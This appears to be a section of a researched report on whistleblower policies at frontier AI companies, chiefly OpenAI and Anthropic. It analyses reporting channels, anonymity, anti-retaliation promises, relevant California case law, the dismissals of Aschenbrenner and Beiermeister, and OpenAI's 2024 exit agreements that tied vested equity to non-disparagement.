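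OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute in a survey that its whistleblowing function could investigate senior management and hire outside experts without approval. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI chose the same answer, the most independent of the three options. When asked how the function obtained technical expertise, however, OpenAI selected only the authority to consult its own AI experts. Unlike Google DeepMind, it did not select a budget for hiring outside experts. So although OpenAI may be free to bring in outside experts, an internal review looks more likely.

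At Anthropic, reports go to the Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO) by default. A researcher who doesn't trust the RSO can instead report to the executive outside the RSO's reporting line, but the Responsible Scaling Policy doesn't guarantee that this executive will keep the report from the RSO or take over the investigation. The researcher may want to ask about both before sharing any details.

### Lawyers and Compliance

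Many companies send whistleblower reports to their lawyers, who know how to interview witnesses and preserve evidence. But these lawyers represent the company. AIWI quotes a warning from the National Whistleblower Center, an American advocacy group, that company lawyers must act "in the best interest of the company, not the whistleblower".

In our example, the company and the researcher may at first both want to know whether the model is dangerous. But if the missing evaluation also broke SB 53, a written finding that it did could become evidence against the company if the Attorney General sued. A lawyer therefore has good reason to be careful about what the finding says, while the researcher needs a clear record of what she reported and what the company found.

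Attorney-client privilege, which protects confidential communications between a client and its lawyers, makes this worse for her because it belongs to the company. If she later sues, the company may try to withhold its lawyers' interview notes and discussions of her report. AIWI points out that OpenAI gives no assurance that it won't. The researcher should therefore keep her own dated record of what she reported and to whom, and consult her own lawyer before handing over anything sensitive.

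Under the 2024 policy, OpenAI directed questions about whistleblowing to its Legal team, which also received reports at a dedicated address. AIWI put Legal's control first among the problems likely to deter well-informed staff. In 2026, OpenAI gave the central role to Compliance, whose job is to make sure the company follows the rules rather than to defend it in court.

At OpenAI, Legal can still receive Misconduct reports, and a team called Security Legal can still lead investigations. OpenAI does not disclose whom the head of Compliance reports to. If the head reports to the general counsel, the company's top lawyer still has authority over the people who handle reports. AIWI considers it ambiguous whether Compliance is independent of Legal, HR and executives. In its appendix for the European Union, OpenAI calls Compliance "the impartial function" for receiving and following up on reports,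 as EU law requires, but the main policy does not describe Compliance that way.

A company could largely resolve the conflict by having Compliance report to a board committee and preventing management from firing its head. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that its board or Audit Committee shares primary responsibility with Compliance or Legal and HR for overseeing the whistleblowing function. That could mean OpenAI has such an arrangement, or only that the directors receive an occasional summary.

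### Complaints about the Responsible Scaling Officer

Anthropic has given different answers to the question of who should hear a complaint about the RSO:

| Document | Recipient of a complaint about the RSO |
|---|---|
| Noncompliance policy, December 2025 | The company's president |
| Revised noncompliance policy, February 2026 | Other senior leaders |
| RSP 3.0 (February 2026) and RSP 3.4 (July 2026) | At least one member of the board among the recipients |

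The president, Daniela Amodei, is senior enough to investigate the RSO, but she is on the management team that launches the models. A commenter on the Alignment Forum post *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Long-Term Benefit* pointed out that she is also related to the chief executive, Dario Amodei. A researcher who believed that the RSO had waived an evaluation under pressure from the chief executive would have had to complain to one of his relatives.

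The revised policy names several senior leaders, so a person making a report can avoid any one of them. But they may all answer to the chief executive, so the wider choice does not make the process independent of management.

Anthropic's RSP 3.0 contains a stronger promise, that a board member will be among the recipients of a report. It took effect in the same month that the company released its revised noncompliance policy internally. The two documents are compatible if one of the senior leaders also sits on the board. But an employee who reads only the noncompliance policy could miss that the RSP entitles her to have a board member receive her report. The RSP is the better document for her to cite, since the board approves it.

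The promise has three limits. It adds a director to the recipients but does not exclude the RSO, so he might still see the complaint. It also does not require that the director come from outside management. Daniela Amodei has sat on Anthropic's board, so a complaint sent to her could satisfy the RSP without reaching an outside director. Finally, somebody has to decide whether a report "concerns the conduct of the RSO". A report that only describes a missing evaluation might not seem to, even if he approved the launch. If the researcher has reason to believe that her report concerns his approval, she should say so in it.

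### Complaints about a chief executive

Complaints about a chief executive are the hardest for a reporting system to handle, because almost everyone who could investigate them works for him. OpenAI has no separate route for such complaints. Its conflict check should keep the chief executive from running the investigation, but the investigator is still likely to be one of his employees. The investigator also consults "the appropriate manager", which makes little sense here because only the board is above the chief executive.

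OpenAI may notify the board's Audit Committee, depending on how serious the allegations are. The 2024 wording was somewhat firmer. It described a process for escalating certain kinds of concern directly to the committee, but did not list those kinds. OpenAI may still follow that process, but its staff can no longer cite it from the policy.

Anthropic's promise to include a board member applies only to complaints about the RSO. If a researcher complained that the chief executive had ordered a launch despite a missing evaluation, the complaint would go by default to the RSO, who makes the final decisions on risk assessments jointly with the chief executive. The other executives who could receive it may not report to the RSO but probably do report to the chief executive. The board would learn of the complaint in its quarterly update at the latest, but the chief executive, Dario Amodei, sits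 on the board. If the RSO had also approved the launch, the researcher could involve a director sooner by making the complaint about both men.

SB 53 is better designed on this point because its quarterly reports to officers and directors bypass anyone the reporter has accused. If she accuses the chief executive, the company must inform the other directors without including him. The rule does not specify who investigates, and the chief executive might still hear about the report, but he cannot be the board's only source of information. AIWI found that OpenAI's policy does not commit to a separate escalation process for reports involving senior leadership.

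This rule helps the reporter only if she accuses a specific person. If she writes that "leadership" skipped the evaluation, the company can argue that she accused nobody in particular. Naming the chief executive triggers the exclusion, but it also makes the report more contentious, and she should not do it without evidence.

### Reaching the board and appealing

OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that staff could submit reports to a board member or board committee, but neither its 2024 nor its 2026 policy lists either as a recipient. The 2026 list of places to report Misconduct begins with "for example", so emailing a director would not break the rules. But OpenAI provides no address for this, and no director has a stated duty to act on such an email. For AI Safety Concerns, Compliance decides whether to send a report to the Safety and Security Committee.

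An Anthropic employee can reach the board directly only if her complaint concerns the Responsible Scaling Officer. Otherwise she has to rely on the quarterly update. The Responsible Scaling Policy also doesn't require the company to send noncompliance reports to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, although it must brief the Trust regularly on models and their risks. This is a missed opportunity, since the trustees are less involved in launching models than the executives who receive the reports. The trustees can request an outside review of a Risk Report, but they may not know that an employee has challenged it.

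Neither company describes an appeal process. AIWI noted this gap at OpenAI, where a reporter who disagrees with Compliance has no stated right to take the case to the Safety and Security Committee. OpenAI warns staff that it may not resolve every safety concern to their "complete satisfaction". Anthropic's RSP has no appeal procedure either. An employee there could file a second report with a different recipient, but the company has not promised that the new recipient would reopen the case.

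Directors can't settle every good-faith disagreement about a launch, so a company could limit appeals to narrow questions, such as whether the investigator had a conflict of interest, overlooked evidence or failed to address the allegation. That last question would matter most to the researcher who reported the missing evaluation. If Compliance told her only that the right people had approved the launch, she could ask a director to find out whether the framework required the test.

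If an employee cannot appeal the handling of her report, her main alternative is to go to a public authority. Companies that want to keep disputes internal have an interest in offering her an appeal first.

### How anonymous reporting works and where it fails

An integrity line protects a reporter by putting an outside vendor between her and her employer. She writes her report on the vendor's website and receives login details for the case. The employer can read the report and any attachments, but the vendor keeps the technical data about her connection. When the investigator has a question, he posts it on the website, and she logs in to answer. OpenAI uses this method to request more information and to invite anonymous reporters to a meeting, which they can decline.

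Two-way contact matters because an anonymous report is easy to abandon. If the investigator can't find the missing evaluation in the records, he can ask the reporter where to look. If the reporter never logs in again, OpenAI may close the case as too vague.

An employer that monitors its laptops or network may be able to see that an employee visited the vendor's site, even if it can't see what she wrote there. The platform can't prevent this, so she should use her own device and an outside connection. She then also relies less on OpenAI's assurance, which she can't verify, that it can't access the identifying metadata.

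Attachments can also identify the reporter. A document may contain the name of the person who saved it, and the company may have a log of everyone who opened it. If only four people opened the evaluation plan in the week before the report, the company can draw up a list of suspects without the vendor's data.

Anonymity fails most seriously when the report's contents point to the person who wrote it. Suppose six people knew that an evaluation was missing, and four of them approved the launch. A report that mentions the missing evaluation leaves two obvious suspects. If one of them had objected in the launch meeting, most colleagues would assume, rightly or wrongly, that she wrote it. No reporting platform can prevent this, because the company has to read the report to investigate.

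OpenAI's preference for raising safety concerns in ordinary discussions makes it more likely that an anonymous reporter will be identified. If a researcher argues openly before turning to the Integrity Line, her colleagues already know what worries her. Talking first may fix the problem quickly, but a researcher who expects to need anonymity may want to use the Integrity Line before she raises the issue with her team.

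The more precisely she describes what happened, the easier the report is to investigate, but the easier she is to identify. She can reduce that risk by citing evidence that many people can see. Anyone with access to the launch record could report that it contains no result for a particular test, but only the participants in a private conversation could give an account of it.

Companies give different assurances about anonymity and confidentiality. xAI told the Future of Life Institute in July 2025 that it did not accept anonymous reports. Later that year it said that it did, but it did not specify any technical measures to protect the reporter's identity. Google DeepMind said it had such measures. OpenAI and Anthropic said they had both technical measures and confidentiality commitments for people who give their names.

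Those commitments are weaker than anonymity. At OpenAI, a named report goes to a limited number of people who need to know about it, and the company decides who they are. In its EU appendix, OpenAI promises to get the reporter's explicit consent before it reveals her identity, or details that would give it away, to anyone beyond authorised staff, unless the law requires disclosure. It doesn't make this promise to reporters elsewhere, such as a researcher in San Francisco.

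In 2024, OpenAI banned trying to identify people who report anonymously, but this ban appears in neither the main text nor the country appendix of its 2026 policy. OpenAI now promises to respect requests for anonymity when people raise AI Safety Concerns through the Integrity Line. That promise covers how the company will handle the report, but it does not clearly forbid a manager from searching access logs or questioning his team to find out who wrote it.

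A manager who searches aggressively for the researcher who made a report might still break OpenAI's rule against retaliation, which covers adverse action intended to discourage people from raising concerns. But the researcher would have to show that the search itself was an adverse action, perhaps before anything else had happened to her. Under the 2024 policy, she only had to show that the manager had tried to identify her.

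## What the promise against retaliation is worth

An employee who reports under her own name, or whose colleagues guess that she reported, has to rely on the company's promise not to retaliate. Someone inside the company may honor it by stopping a manager from punishing her. If nobody does, she may ask a court to enforce the promise, which is much harder.

### The acts each company lists

OpenAI counts an adverse action as retaliation if the company takes it because someone used her rights under the policy, or to discourage her or others from raising concerns. A manager who moves a researcher off a project as a warning to the rest of the team would therefore be retaliating even if the researcher hadn't reported anything. The promise also protects people who take part in an investigation, refuse to join in misconduct or help someone else report.

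OpenAI's examples of retaliation include attempted dismissal, demotion, reduced responsibilities, harassment and subtler forms such as "a pattern of intentionally isolating you". An employee would struggle to show a pattern if colleagues left her out of one meeting, but she would have a case if they left her out for a month.

The list in Anthropic's policy on RSP breaches is longer and includes isolation, blacklisting and "hindering any earned benefits". Blacklisting means damaging someone's chances of work elsewhere, which is a serious threat in a field with few employers. The wording on benefits closely resembles the demand in the June 2024 open letter that companies not hinder "any vested economic benefit".

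A policy that lists more forms of retaliation doesn't necessarily prohibit more of them. OpenAI's definition covers "any adverse action", which would include blacklisting a current employee even though OpenAI doesn't mention blacklisting. Anthropic's list names it, so an employee wouldn't have to argue that it counts. Blacklisting also tends to happen after people leave, and OpenAI's definition doesn't clearly cover former employees.

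### Honest feedback and performance management

OpenAI ends its definition of retaliation with an exclusion: "Retaliation does not include honest feedback or performance management." The company has a legitimate reason for this, because someone who reports a concern in March may do poor work in May, and her manager has to be able to tell her so.

But OpenAI doesn't need the exclusion for that purpose. Under the rest of the definition, criticism is retaliation only if the manager made it because of a report, so unrelated criticism is already allowed. The exclusion changes the result only when the report did influence the criticism, which is when an employee needs protection.

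Suppose a manager has always ignored small mistakes. After a researcher reports him, he starts recording each of hers, and six months later he gives her a poor rating. Every entry is accurate, so he can call the rating honest feedback. She can answer that he singled her out for negative treatment because she raised a concern, which OpenAI lists as retaliation. OpenAI's definition supports both arguments, and the company does not specify which part prevails.

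"Performance management" is also a broad term that can include formal warnings, improvement plans and low ratings, which often come before a dismissal. The EU's Code of Practice, which OpenAI has signed, counts negative evaluations as retaliation. OpenAI could fix this by excluding only feedback and performance management that the employee would have received without her report.

### Good faith

Both companies' promises depend on good faith, which in policies of this kind means a reasonable belief that the concern is real, even if it proves mistaken. OpenAI's standard is easy to meet because an employee needs only a reasonable belief that misconduct "may have occurred" or that a safety concern needs more attention. An employee who finds no record of a required test meets that standard, even if the results later turn up in another folder.

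A whistleblower's motives don't matter under this definition. A researcher who dislikes her manager and hopes to embarrass him still acts in good faith if she has reasonable grounds for the report. The rule is sensible because an inquiry into why she reported would distract from whether the model is safe.

OpenAI treats a report as bad faith if the person knows it to be false or misleading. That leaves a gap for someone who sincerely believes something on poor evidence. She hasn't acted in bad faith, but she also fails the test for good faith, which requires a reasonable belief. An employee can reduce this risk by separating what she saw from what she infers. "I found no result for this test" is hard to call unreasonable, whereas "the team hid the result" needs more evidence.

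### Who hears a complaint of retaliation

At Anthropic, an employee who thinks she has suffered retaliation takes her complaint to her manager or to the People team, the company's human resources department. If her manager is the one retaliating, she can go only to the People team, which works for the same executives.

She may have a better route through the noncompliance channel. Anthropic commits in the RSP to protecting people who report noncompliance, so retaliating against one of them arguably breaches the RSP too. She could report the retaliation as a breach, so that it reaches the board in the quarterly update. She would do well to go to the People team as well, because it can act on her pay or reporting line faster than the board can.

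OpenAI classes retaliation as misconduct, so an employee can report it to Compliance, HR or the Integrity Line. A researcher whose manager punishes her for raising an AI safety concern can therefore ask for a formal investigation of the punishment, even though the concern itself doesn't get one.

OpenAI says it may follow up 30 to 45 days after a case closes, but it describes this only for misconduct cases. A researcher who raised an AI safety concern may therefore have to bring up any retaliation herself.

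The check also comes too early to catch much retaliation. Managers usually decide ratings, bonuses and promotions once or twice a year, and a manager careful to hide retaliation will wait before acting. A company that wanted to find retaliation would compare the whistleblower's ratings and pay with her colleagues' a year after the report.

### When a court would enforce the promise

A company's promise can matter in court even if it creates no rights of its own. If OpenAI dismissed an employee and its investigators ignored company procedure in her case, she could use that as evidence that the stated reason for her dismissal was false. But to sue over the broken promise itself, she would need a legal theory that makes it binding.

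The simplest way to make the promise enforceable is an express contract. If an employee's signed employment agreement incorporates the whistleblower policy, the promise becomes a term of that agreement. Few American employers would agree to that. OpenAI's policy contains no such binding language, and AIWI points out that the company doesn't tell employees its promise may be voluntary.

Without an express term, she can argue that the company's conduct created an implied contract. In the leading California case, *Foley v. Interactive Data Corp.* (1988), the company dismissed Daniel Foley after he reported to an executive that the FBI was investigating his new supervisor for embezzling from a previous employer. The California Supreme Court let him argue that the company's assurances of job security, its termination guidelines and his record of promotions had together created an implied promise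 not to dismiss him without good cause.

At-will disclaimers are the main obstacle to enforcing the promise. In *Guz v. Bechtel National* (2000), the California Supreme Court held that a disclaimer in a handbook doesn't always defeat an implied contract. But it noted that most courts applying California law had refused to let an implied understanding override an at-will term in a written agreement the employee had signed. An employee therefore has reason to check her offer letter before the handbook.

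She could reply that the two documents don't conflict, because the company may dismiss her for any lawful reason except the one it has promised not to use. That is a reasonable reading, and a non-retaliation commitment is much narrower than a promise of job security. But offer letters often add that only a document signed by a senior executive can change the at-will arrangement, and a policy on a website doesn't meet that requirement.

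She might also invoke promissory estoppel, a doctrine that lets courts enforce a clear promise on which someone reasonably relied to her detriment. OpenAI's assurance that it "will protect you from Retaliation" is clear enough, and an employee who reported because of it has relied on it. The company would answer that her reliance was unreasonable because she had signed an at-will agreement.

California also allows a separate claim for dismissals that violate public policy, with possible punitive damages. The policy has to come from a constitution, a statute or a similar legal source, not from the company's own rules. Foley lost this claim because the court reasoned that his report served his employer's private interest, not the public's. A researcher who reports a public danger has a better argument, but she still has to connect the danger to a law.

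Employees in other states may find the promise harder to enforce. In *Murphy v. American Home Products* (1983), an employee alleged that the company had dismissed him for reporting accounting improprieties to top management, as its rules required him to do. New York's highest court rejected his claim of wrongful dismissal. New York has since widened its whistleblower statute, so the statute is a better starting point for an employee there than the company's policy.

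Companies can also withdraw a promise. Under *Asmus v. Pacific Bell* (2000), a California employer may end a policy with no set end date after a reasonable time, if it gives reasonable notice and does not take away benefits employees have already earned. An employee who reported while the promise was in force can argue that it still covers her report, which is another reason to keep a dated copy of the policy.

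### Arbitration

Even a good claim may never reach a judge, because many American employment contracts require arbitration, in which a private arbitrator decides the dispute. Federal law generally makes arbitration clauses enforceable. California courts require some safeguards in the arbitration of employees' statutory claims, including a neutral arbitrator, a written decision and the same remedies a court could award.

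Even when an arbitrator is fair to the employee, arbitration can leave everyone else uninformed because hearings are private. There is also no jury, and the losing side has very limited grounds for appeal. If a company retaliated against three people in three years, each might arbitrate without learning about the others, even though a pattern of retaliation would be among the best evidence of motive.

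Neither OpenAI's general rules on raising concerns nor AIWI's assessment of them mentions arbitration, so an employee has to check her own contract. If it has an arbitration clause, she needs to know whether the clause covers retaliation claims and whether she had a period to opt out. Sarbanes-Oxley already makes such clauses unenforceable for whistleblower claims brought under it. Sayidali and colleagues count a similar ban among the strengths of the AI bills before Congress, because companies use the clauses to keep disputes out of public view.

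### Anthropic's phrase "protected by law"

Anthropic defines a protected activity as one "protected by law" and then lists examples, including internal reports of RSP breaches. AIWI could not tell which law Anthropic meant and planned to ask the company.

No law protects a report simply because it concerns the RSP, which Anthropic calls "our voluntary framework". A statute may still protect the report if a breach of the RSP creates a catastrophic danger or also violates a law, such as SB 53 or the EU's AI Act. Breaking a public promise can also violate consumer protection law.

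Suppose Anthropic missed an internal deadline that appears only in the RSP, the delay endangered nobody, and the company said nothing false about it. Probably no statute would protect an employee who reported this, but Anthropic's list covers such a report.

The definition can be read in two ways. Anthropic may be promising to treat everything on the list as protected, whether or not a statute requires it. Or the words "protected by law" may limit the list, so that an RSP report counts only when some statute covers it. The first reading is more natural, because Anthropic probably wouldn't name these reports in a policy about RSP breaches if it meant to exclude most of them. Courts also tend to read an unclear contract against the party that wrote it.

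That rule helps only if the policy is a contract. If it isn't, an employee who believed the law protected her may learn after she is fired that she had only the company's word. A general statement about the law is worse than no statement if it leads someone to skip legal advice. Anthropic could remove the doubt by promising not to retaliate for RSP reports "whether or not any law protects them".

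### Why motive is hard to prove

Few managers write down that they are dismissing someone for reporting a concern. The employee has to prove it from circumstances, and the company holds most of the evidence. Lawyers usually look for five things:

- whether the person who decided on the dismissal knew about the report
- how soon after the report the treatment changed
- whether the company treated colleagues with similar records in the same way
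- whether its explanation changed over time
- whether it followed its normal procedure.

Reporting anonymously lowers the risk of retaliation but makes retaliation harder to prove. A company can't punish an employee for a report if it doesn't know she wrote it, but if her manager guesses correctly and dismisses her, she has to prove that he guessed. An employee who learns that colleagues have identified her should therefore make a dated note of who told her and when.

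Timing alone is weak evidence of retaliation. A dismissal a week after a report looks suspicious, but it may have been coming anyway, since people also report concerns when they already expect trouble at work. Comparing how the company treated the employee and their colleagues is more persuasive, but employees can rarely see their colleagues' files without a lawsuit.

OpenAI cited a "significant breach of trust" when it dismissed three safety researchers in October 2026, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). A reason this vague is harder to disprove than a specific one, such as a missed deadline, because lost trust is a state of mind.

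### One dismissal under two standards of proof

How much an employee must prove depends on the law she sues under. Some laws require her to show that the company would have kept her if she had not made the report. Others require her to show only that the report contributed to her dismissal, after which the company must prove that it would have dismissed her anyway.

Suppose a researcher reports a missing evaluation in March. She misses two deadlines in April and May, and in June the company dismisses her for missing them. One colleague with a similar record received only a warning, but another lost his job. Her manager had written to a friend that she had been "difficult since the launch". After hearing the evidence, a judge is unsure what happened and considers three possibilities:

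| What may have happened | Probability |
|---|---|
| The report played no part | 30% |
| The report contributed, but the company would have dismissed her anyway | 30% |
| The report was decisive | 40% |

If she must prove that the report was decisive, she loses, because in a civil case she normally has to show that her account is more likely true than not, and a 40% chance is not enough.

If she has to prove only that the report contributed to her dismissal, she succeeds, because the second and third possibilities add up to 70%. The company must then prove that it would have dismissed her anyway, which is true in the first and second possibilities, or 60%. But SB 53 and some other whistleblower laws require the company to prove this by clear and convincing evidence, which California courts describe as making a fact highly probable. Judges don't put a number on this, but if it means something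 like 75%, the company falls short and she wins on the same evidence.

OpenAI's own promise probably uses the harder standard. It defines retaliation as action taken "because" someone exercised their rights. In *University of Texas Southwestern Medical Center v. Nassar* (2013), the US Supreme Court read the same word in a federal employment statute to require a decisive cause. A court isn't bound to read a company policy the same way, but a lawyer for the company would argue that it should.

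Neither standard requires proof that the manager was hostile to whistleblowers. In *Murray v. UBS Securities* (2024), the Supreme Court held that an employee suing under Sarbanes-Oxley must show that his report contributed to the dismissal, but does not have to show that his employer acted with "retaliatory intent". An executive who dismissed a whistleblower because he sincerely thought she had become a distraction could still be liable.

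### Leopold Aschenbrenner

In April 2024, OpenAI dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner, a researcher on its superalignment team, which worked on how to control AI systems more capable than people. Woo and Palazzolo first reported in The Information that he and another researcher, Pavel Izmailov, had lost their jobs for allegedly leaking information. The reporters could not establish what either man was accused of leaking.

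Aschenbrenner gave his account that June in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He said that in 2023 he wrote an internal memo arguing that OpenAI's security was "egregiously insufficient" to stop foreign actors from stealing its model weights or key research secrets. He showed it to colleagues and a few company leaders, who mostly found it helpful. After a major security incident some weeks later, he sent it to a couple of board members. The board pressed management about security, management was angry with him, and HR gave him an official warning.

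The alleged leak was a separate document on preparing for artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he had shared with three outside researchers for feedback. He said this was normal at OpenAI and that he had first removed a sensitive reference. When he pressed the company to say what was confidential, it pointed to a line about planning for AGI by 2027 or 2028.

OpenAI found the document after a company lawyer questioned Aschenbrenner about his views on AI, his team's loyalty and his conduct when the board briefly removed Sam Altman. It also accused him of not being forthcoming during the investigation and of discussing policy with outsiders in ways it disliked. According to Aschenbrenner, the company told him it was firing him rather than warning him because he had already been warned over the security memo.

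OpenAI disputes this. According to NDTV, a spokesperson told Business Insider that the employee was not dismissed for the concerns he had raised internally and with the board, and that the company disagreed with many of his later claims about its work. OpenAI did not respond to a request for comment for Transformer's *OpenAI employee says he was fired for raising security concerns to board*.

If Aschenbrenner's account is accurate, he could meet even the harder standard of proof. By his account, the leak started the process, but his employer gave the memo as the reason he was fired rather than warned. Few people who suspect retaliation have that kind of evidence. He also said he had been promoted a few months earlier, which makes poor performance an unlikely explanation.

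But Aschenbrenner's account is the only public evidence of what OpenAI told him. Nobody has published the warning, a dismissal letter or notes of the meeting. Izmailov's case could help explain why Aschenbrenner was dismissed. If Izmailov had shared something equally minor and had never complained to the board, his dismissal would suggest that OpenAI treated any leak as grounds for dismissal. If his leak was far more serious, Aschenbrenner's treatment would look harsher. The lawyer's questions suggest a third explanation, that management doubted Aschenbrenner's loyalty after the fight over Altman, which an at-will employer can usually dismiss someone for.

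Even if Aschenbrenner had proved in court that the memo cost him his job, he might still have lost, because no law obviously protected the memo. Poor protection against espionage was not clearly illegal, SB 53 did not yet exist, and OpenAI had no published whistleblower policy. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, still a bill, would cover complaints like his about security lapses that might let someone steal advanced AI technology.

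OpenAI's current policy would probably treat such a memo as a safety concern, although it does not list the board as a recipient. But he says a formal HR warning decided the outcome, and the company could describe such a warning as performance management, which would exclude it from the company's definition of retaliation.

### Ryan Beiermeister

Ryan Beiermeister was OpenAI's vice president of product policy. She led the team that wrote the rules for using the company's products and designed their enforcement. OpenAI dismissed her in early January 2026, after a leave of absence. The Wall Street Journal first reported the dismissal in February, and most of what outsiders know comes from the newspaper's unnamed sources.

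She had opposed OpenAI's plan, which Altman had announced the previous October, to let adults have erotic conversations with ChatGPT in an "adult mode". According to sofokleous10.gr's *OpenAI* (2026), a Greek summary of the Journal's report, she doubted that OpenAI could reliably block child exploitation material or keep minors away from the erotic content. She also worried that users would become more emotionally attached to AI personalities. Members of the company's advisory council on well-being and AI had also asked OpenAI to reconsider the plan.

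OpenAI told the executive who had opposed ChatGPT's "adult mode" that it fired her for sex discrimination against a male colleague. Gizmodo reported in *OpenAI Safety VP Reportedly Fired for Sexual Discrimination Against Her Male Colleague* that she called the allegation "absolutely false". The company said that she had made valuable contributions and that her departure "was not related to any issue she raised". Thubron (2026), in *OpenAI executive who opposed ChatGPT "adult mode" fired over sex discrimination claim*, adds that the male colleague made the accusation himself.

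Sayidali and colleagues emphasise that OpenAI dismissed her within weeks of her objections, but this timing is weaker evidence of retaliation than it seems. Her job was to judge risky launches, so almost any dismissal would have come soon after an objection. The council's doubts support her good faith, since others shared her worry, but they are not evidence of why the company dismissed her.

If the law required a decisive cause, Beiermeister would have to show that OpenAI would not have dismissed her over the discrimination complaint alone. Under the easier standard, she would have to show that her objections played some part, and OpenAI would then need strong evidence that it would have dismissed any vice president over the same complaint. The best evidence would be the investigation file and the company's treatment of other executives accused of similar conduct, neither of which is public.

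Outsiders also don't know what she allegedly did, who investigated it, or whether the person who decided to dismiss her had been involved in the argument over adult mode. It is unclear whether she raised her objections only in launch discussions or also through a reporting channel. Sayidali and colleagues conclude that almost no one could prove her dismissal was retaliation. The public evidence also doesn't rule out retaliation.

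As with Aschenbrenner, the law might not have covered her concerns. Emotional attachment to a chatbot is not a catastrophic risk under SB 53. California's general whistleblower statute could protect her if she warned that the launch would break the laws on child exploitation material, but probably not if she only called it unwise.

She also probably missed OpenAI's revised policy, dated 12 January 2026, by a few days. Under the 2024 version, OpenAI sent complaints about launches back to the teams responsible for those launches. The new version would classify her worries about minors as an AI safety concern and protect her for raising them. It would not give her access to the investigation file. OpenAI has a legitimate reason to keep that file private, because it would expose the colleague who complained.

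## Equity and exit agreements

An employee of a frontier AI company who loses her job after reporting a concern usually loses more than her salary, because much of her pay is equity. Quartz, citing financial projections that the Wall Street Journal first reported, puts OpenAI's average stock-based pay at $1.5 million per employee in 2025. A few very large grants may raise that average, but it is still several times what Alphabet or Meta disclosed before they went public.

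### How equity gives the company leverage

Equity normally vests in instalments on set dates, and vesting stops if the employee leaves or the company dismisses her. Many start-ups also make new staff wait up to a year before anything vests, so someone who reports a danger in her first months may leave with no shares. OpenAI ended a vesting restriction for new hires in December 2025 while competing for staff, according to Fortune (2025).

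Vested shares in a private company are hard to sell. The holder has to wait for a stock market listing or a tender offer, in which the company arranges for buyers to purchase shares from staff at a set price. After a listing, a lockup period usually bars insiders from selling for some months. *‘I’m just stuck’* (Roytburg, 2026) describes Andrew Ho, a researcher who left OpenAI in July 2026 after eight months. He said he had about $700,000 in shares that he could not legally sell until after the company's listing and lockup, and that they were a "huge proportion" of his net worth.

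The day after he left, Ho publicly advised his former colleagues to sell their shares if they could, because he thought the frontier companies were overvalued. So at least one former employee with locked-up shares has felt free to speak negatively about the company's prospects. But his criticism was about the share price, and an employee who accuses the company of hiding a danger may expect a harsher response.

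The company also drafts the equity agreement, decides who may sell shares in a tender offer, and prepares the documents it asks departing employees to sign. An employee who has read only the whistleblower policy may not know what the equity and exit documents allow.

### What OpenAI asked departing staff to sign

On 17 May 2024, the news site Vox revealed the terms of OpenAI's exit agreement. According to a passage from the article quoted in Willison (2024), the agreement barred former employees from criticising OpenAI for the rest of their lives, and even admitting that it existed was a violation. Anyone who refused to sign, or who signed and later broke it, could lose all their vested equity.

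Companies often ask departing staff not to criticise them, but they normally offer severance of a few weeks' or months' pay in return. Someone who refuses keeps everything they have already earned. OpenAI instead made departing staff's vested equity depend on signing. Chambord Benton-Hayes, a California employment lawyer, told Vox that the threat to their equity was "egregious and unusual".

Documents that later leaked show how OpenAI pressured departing employees to sign. A separation letter told the employee to sign a release of claims within 60 days to keep any vested units, the form of equity OpenAI then used. A release of claims gives up the right to sue, so the agreement, which most people signed, restricted lawsuits as well as criticism. In at least two cases the paperwork expired after seven days. When one person asked for another week to review it, a company representative insisted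 on the deadline. Another, who wanted two more weeks, was told that refusing to sign "could impact your equity".

One former employee hired a lawyer and declined to sign the exit agreement. OpenAI stopped threatening to cancel his units and instead warned that it would exclude him from future tender offers. He would still have owned the units, but he might have waited years for a chance to sell them. A company can use this tactic and still truthfully say it has never taken anyone's vested equity.

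The founding documents of the company that held OpenAI's employee equity let OpenAI reduce the vested equity of anyone it dismissed to zero, at its "sole and absolute discretion", and choose who could take part in tender offers. These powers were more dangerous to a whistleblower than the exit agreement, which at least let someone who resigned keep her equity by promising silence. A researcher dismissed after making a report could have lost hers even if she signed.

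### What OpenAI withdrew

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, responded on 18 May that "vested equity is vested equity, full stop". According to Getahun's *Sam Altman addresses 'potential equity cancellation' in OpenAI exit agreements*, Altman also claimed that the company had never enforced the provision and that he had not known about it. He invited worried former employees who had signed an agreement to contact him. A commenter in an online discussion started by simeon_c pointed out that the offer left out people who had refused to sign.

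Four days later, Vox published the founding documents, dated 10 April 2023 and signed by Altman. His signature doesn't prove that he knew about the clauses, since chief executives sign long documents that they haven't read closely, but it makes it hard to blame the threat on an overzealous HR department. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told staff that the provision dated from 2019 and that the company had noticed it about a month earlier. Kwon himself had signed a letter telling a departing employee to sign or lose the units.

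On 23 May, OpenAI told former employees that it "has not canceled, and will not cancel, any Vested Units", whether or not they had signed an exit agreement, according to a CNBC report carried by NBC Los Angeles. It also promised not to enforce the agreements' non-disparagement clauses or their non-solicitation clauses, which typically stop former staff from recruiting their old colleagues. A spokesperson added that OpenAI would remove non-disparagement clauses from its standard exit paperwork.

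Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) reported that OpenAI had released "a majority" of past employees from these clauses. OpenAI made an exception for mutual clauses, in which the company had also promised not to criticise the employee, and did not say how many people they covered. Senior people who negotiate their departures are the most likely to have such clauses, and they may also know the most about how the company made its decisions.

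In its statements that month, OpenAI did not mention its power to cancel a dismissed employee's equity or to choose who could sell. When Vox asked about tender offers, a spokesperson answered that former employees had historically been able to sell at the same price wherever they worked, and "we don't expect that to change", which is weaker than a promise. The Information reports that OpenAI has since dropped the exit policy, but current employees may still want to check whether the documents governing their shares contain such powers.

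### What Daniel Kokotajlo risked

Daniel Kokotajlo refused to sign the exit agreement when he left OpenAI in April 2024. In a New York Times report carried by the NZ Herald, he valued his vested equity at roughly $1.7 million, the vast majority of his net worth, and said he had been prepared to forfeit all of it. TIME put the figure at about $2 million. Both figures are estimates because the equity had no public market price.

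Before OpenAI backed down, Kokotajlo wrote in the discussion started by simeon_c that the equity he "gave up" would probably have been at least 85% of his family's wealth. If that share and the $1.7 million figure are both right, his family would have had about $300,000 left. OpenAI's message of 23 May covered people who had not signed, which implies that he kept the units he had accepted losing.

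He was still bound by the confidentiality agreement he had signed when he joined. Refusing the exit agreement only spared him a further duty never to criticise the company. He wrote that he wanted to remain free to criticise it, although he was not yet sure how he would use that freedom. He put nearly all his savings at risk to keep it, which most people would find hard to do.
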